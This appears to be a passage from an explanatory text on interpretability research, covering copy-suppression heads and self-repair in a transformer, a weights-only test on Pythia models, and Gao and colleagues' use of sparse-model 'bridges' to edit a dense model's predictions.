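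Head 11.10, in the layer after 10.7, also suppresses copies. If 10.7 has already lowered the prediction of "Mary", less of that prediction remains for 11.10 to respond to, so removing 10.7 should make 11.10 suppress more. *Copy Suppression* reports that this often happens, and that the route through 11.10 accounts for up to half of the indirect effect of 10.7 on the loss. The rule therefore explains a case of self-repair between two heads without assuming that either is a spare.

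A test on the weights alone found weaker instances of the same behaviour in another family of models, Pythia, even though those models were trained without dropout. The test checks whether predicting a token leads a head to attend to earlier copies of that token. A rule for one head covers only that head's contribution, however many texts it holds on. To predict the next word, one would need similar rules for the rest of the network.

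Gao and colleagues tested a different kind of intervention, using an explanation of a sparse model to predict how to change a dense one. They trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model and back. They found a channel in the sparse model that records whether a single or double quotation mark opened a string. On a prompt with a double mark, they set this channel to its value for a single mark, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

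A second edit was meant to make the dense model treat "return True" as if it were "while True", which ends in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than with the first edit. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The training also pushes the sparse model to match the dense one layer by layer, so the edits are not evidence that a dense model would learn the same channels on its own. If the method works at a larger scale, some of the compute used for sparse training would be easier to justify, because researchers could train a sparse model for one narrow kind of behaviour and use it to study a dense model already in use.
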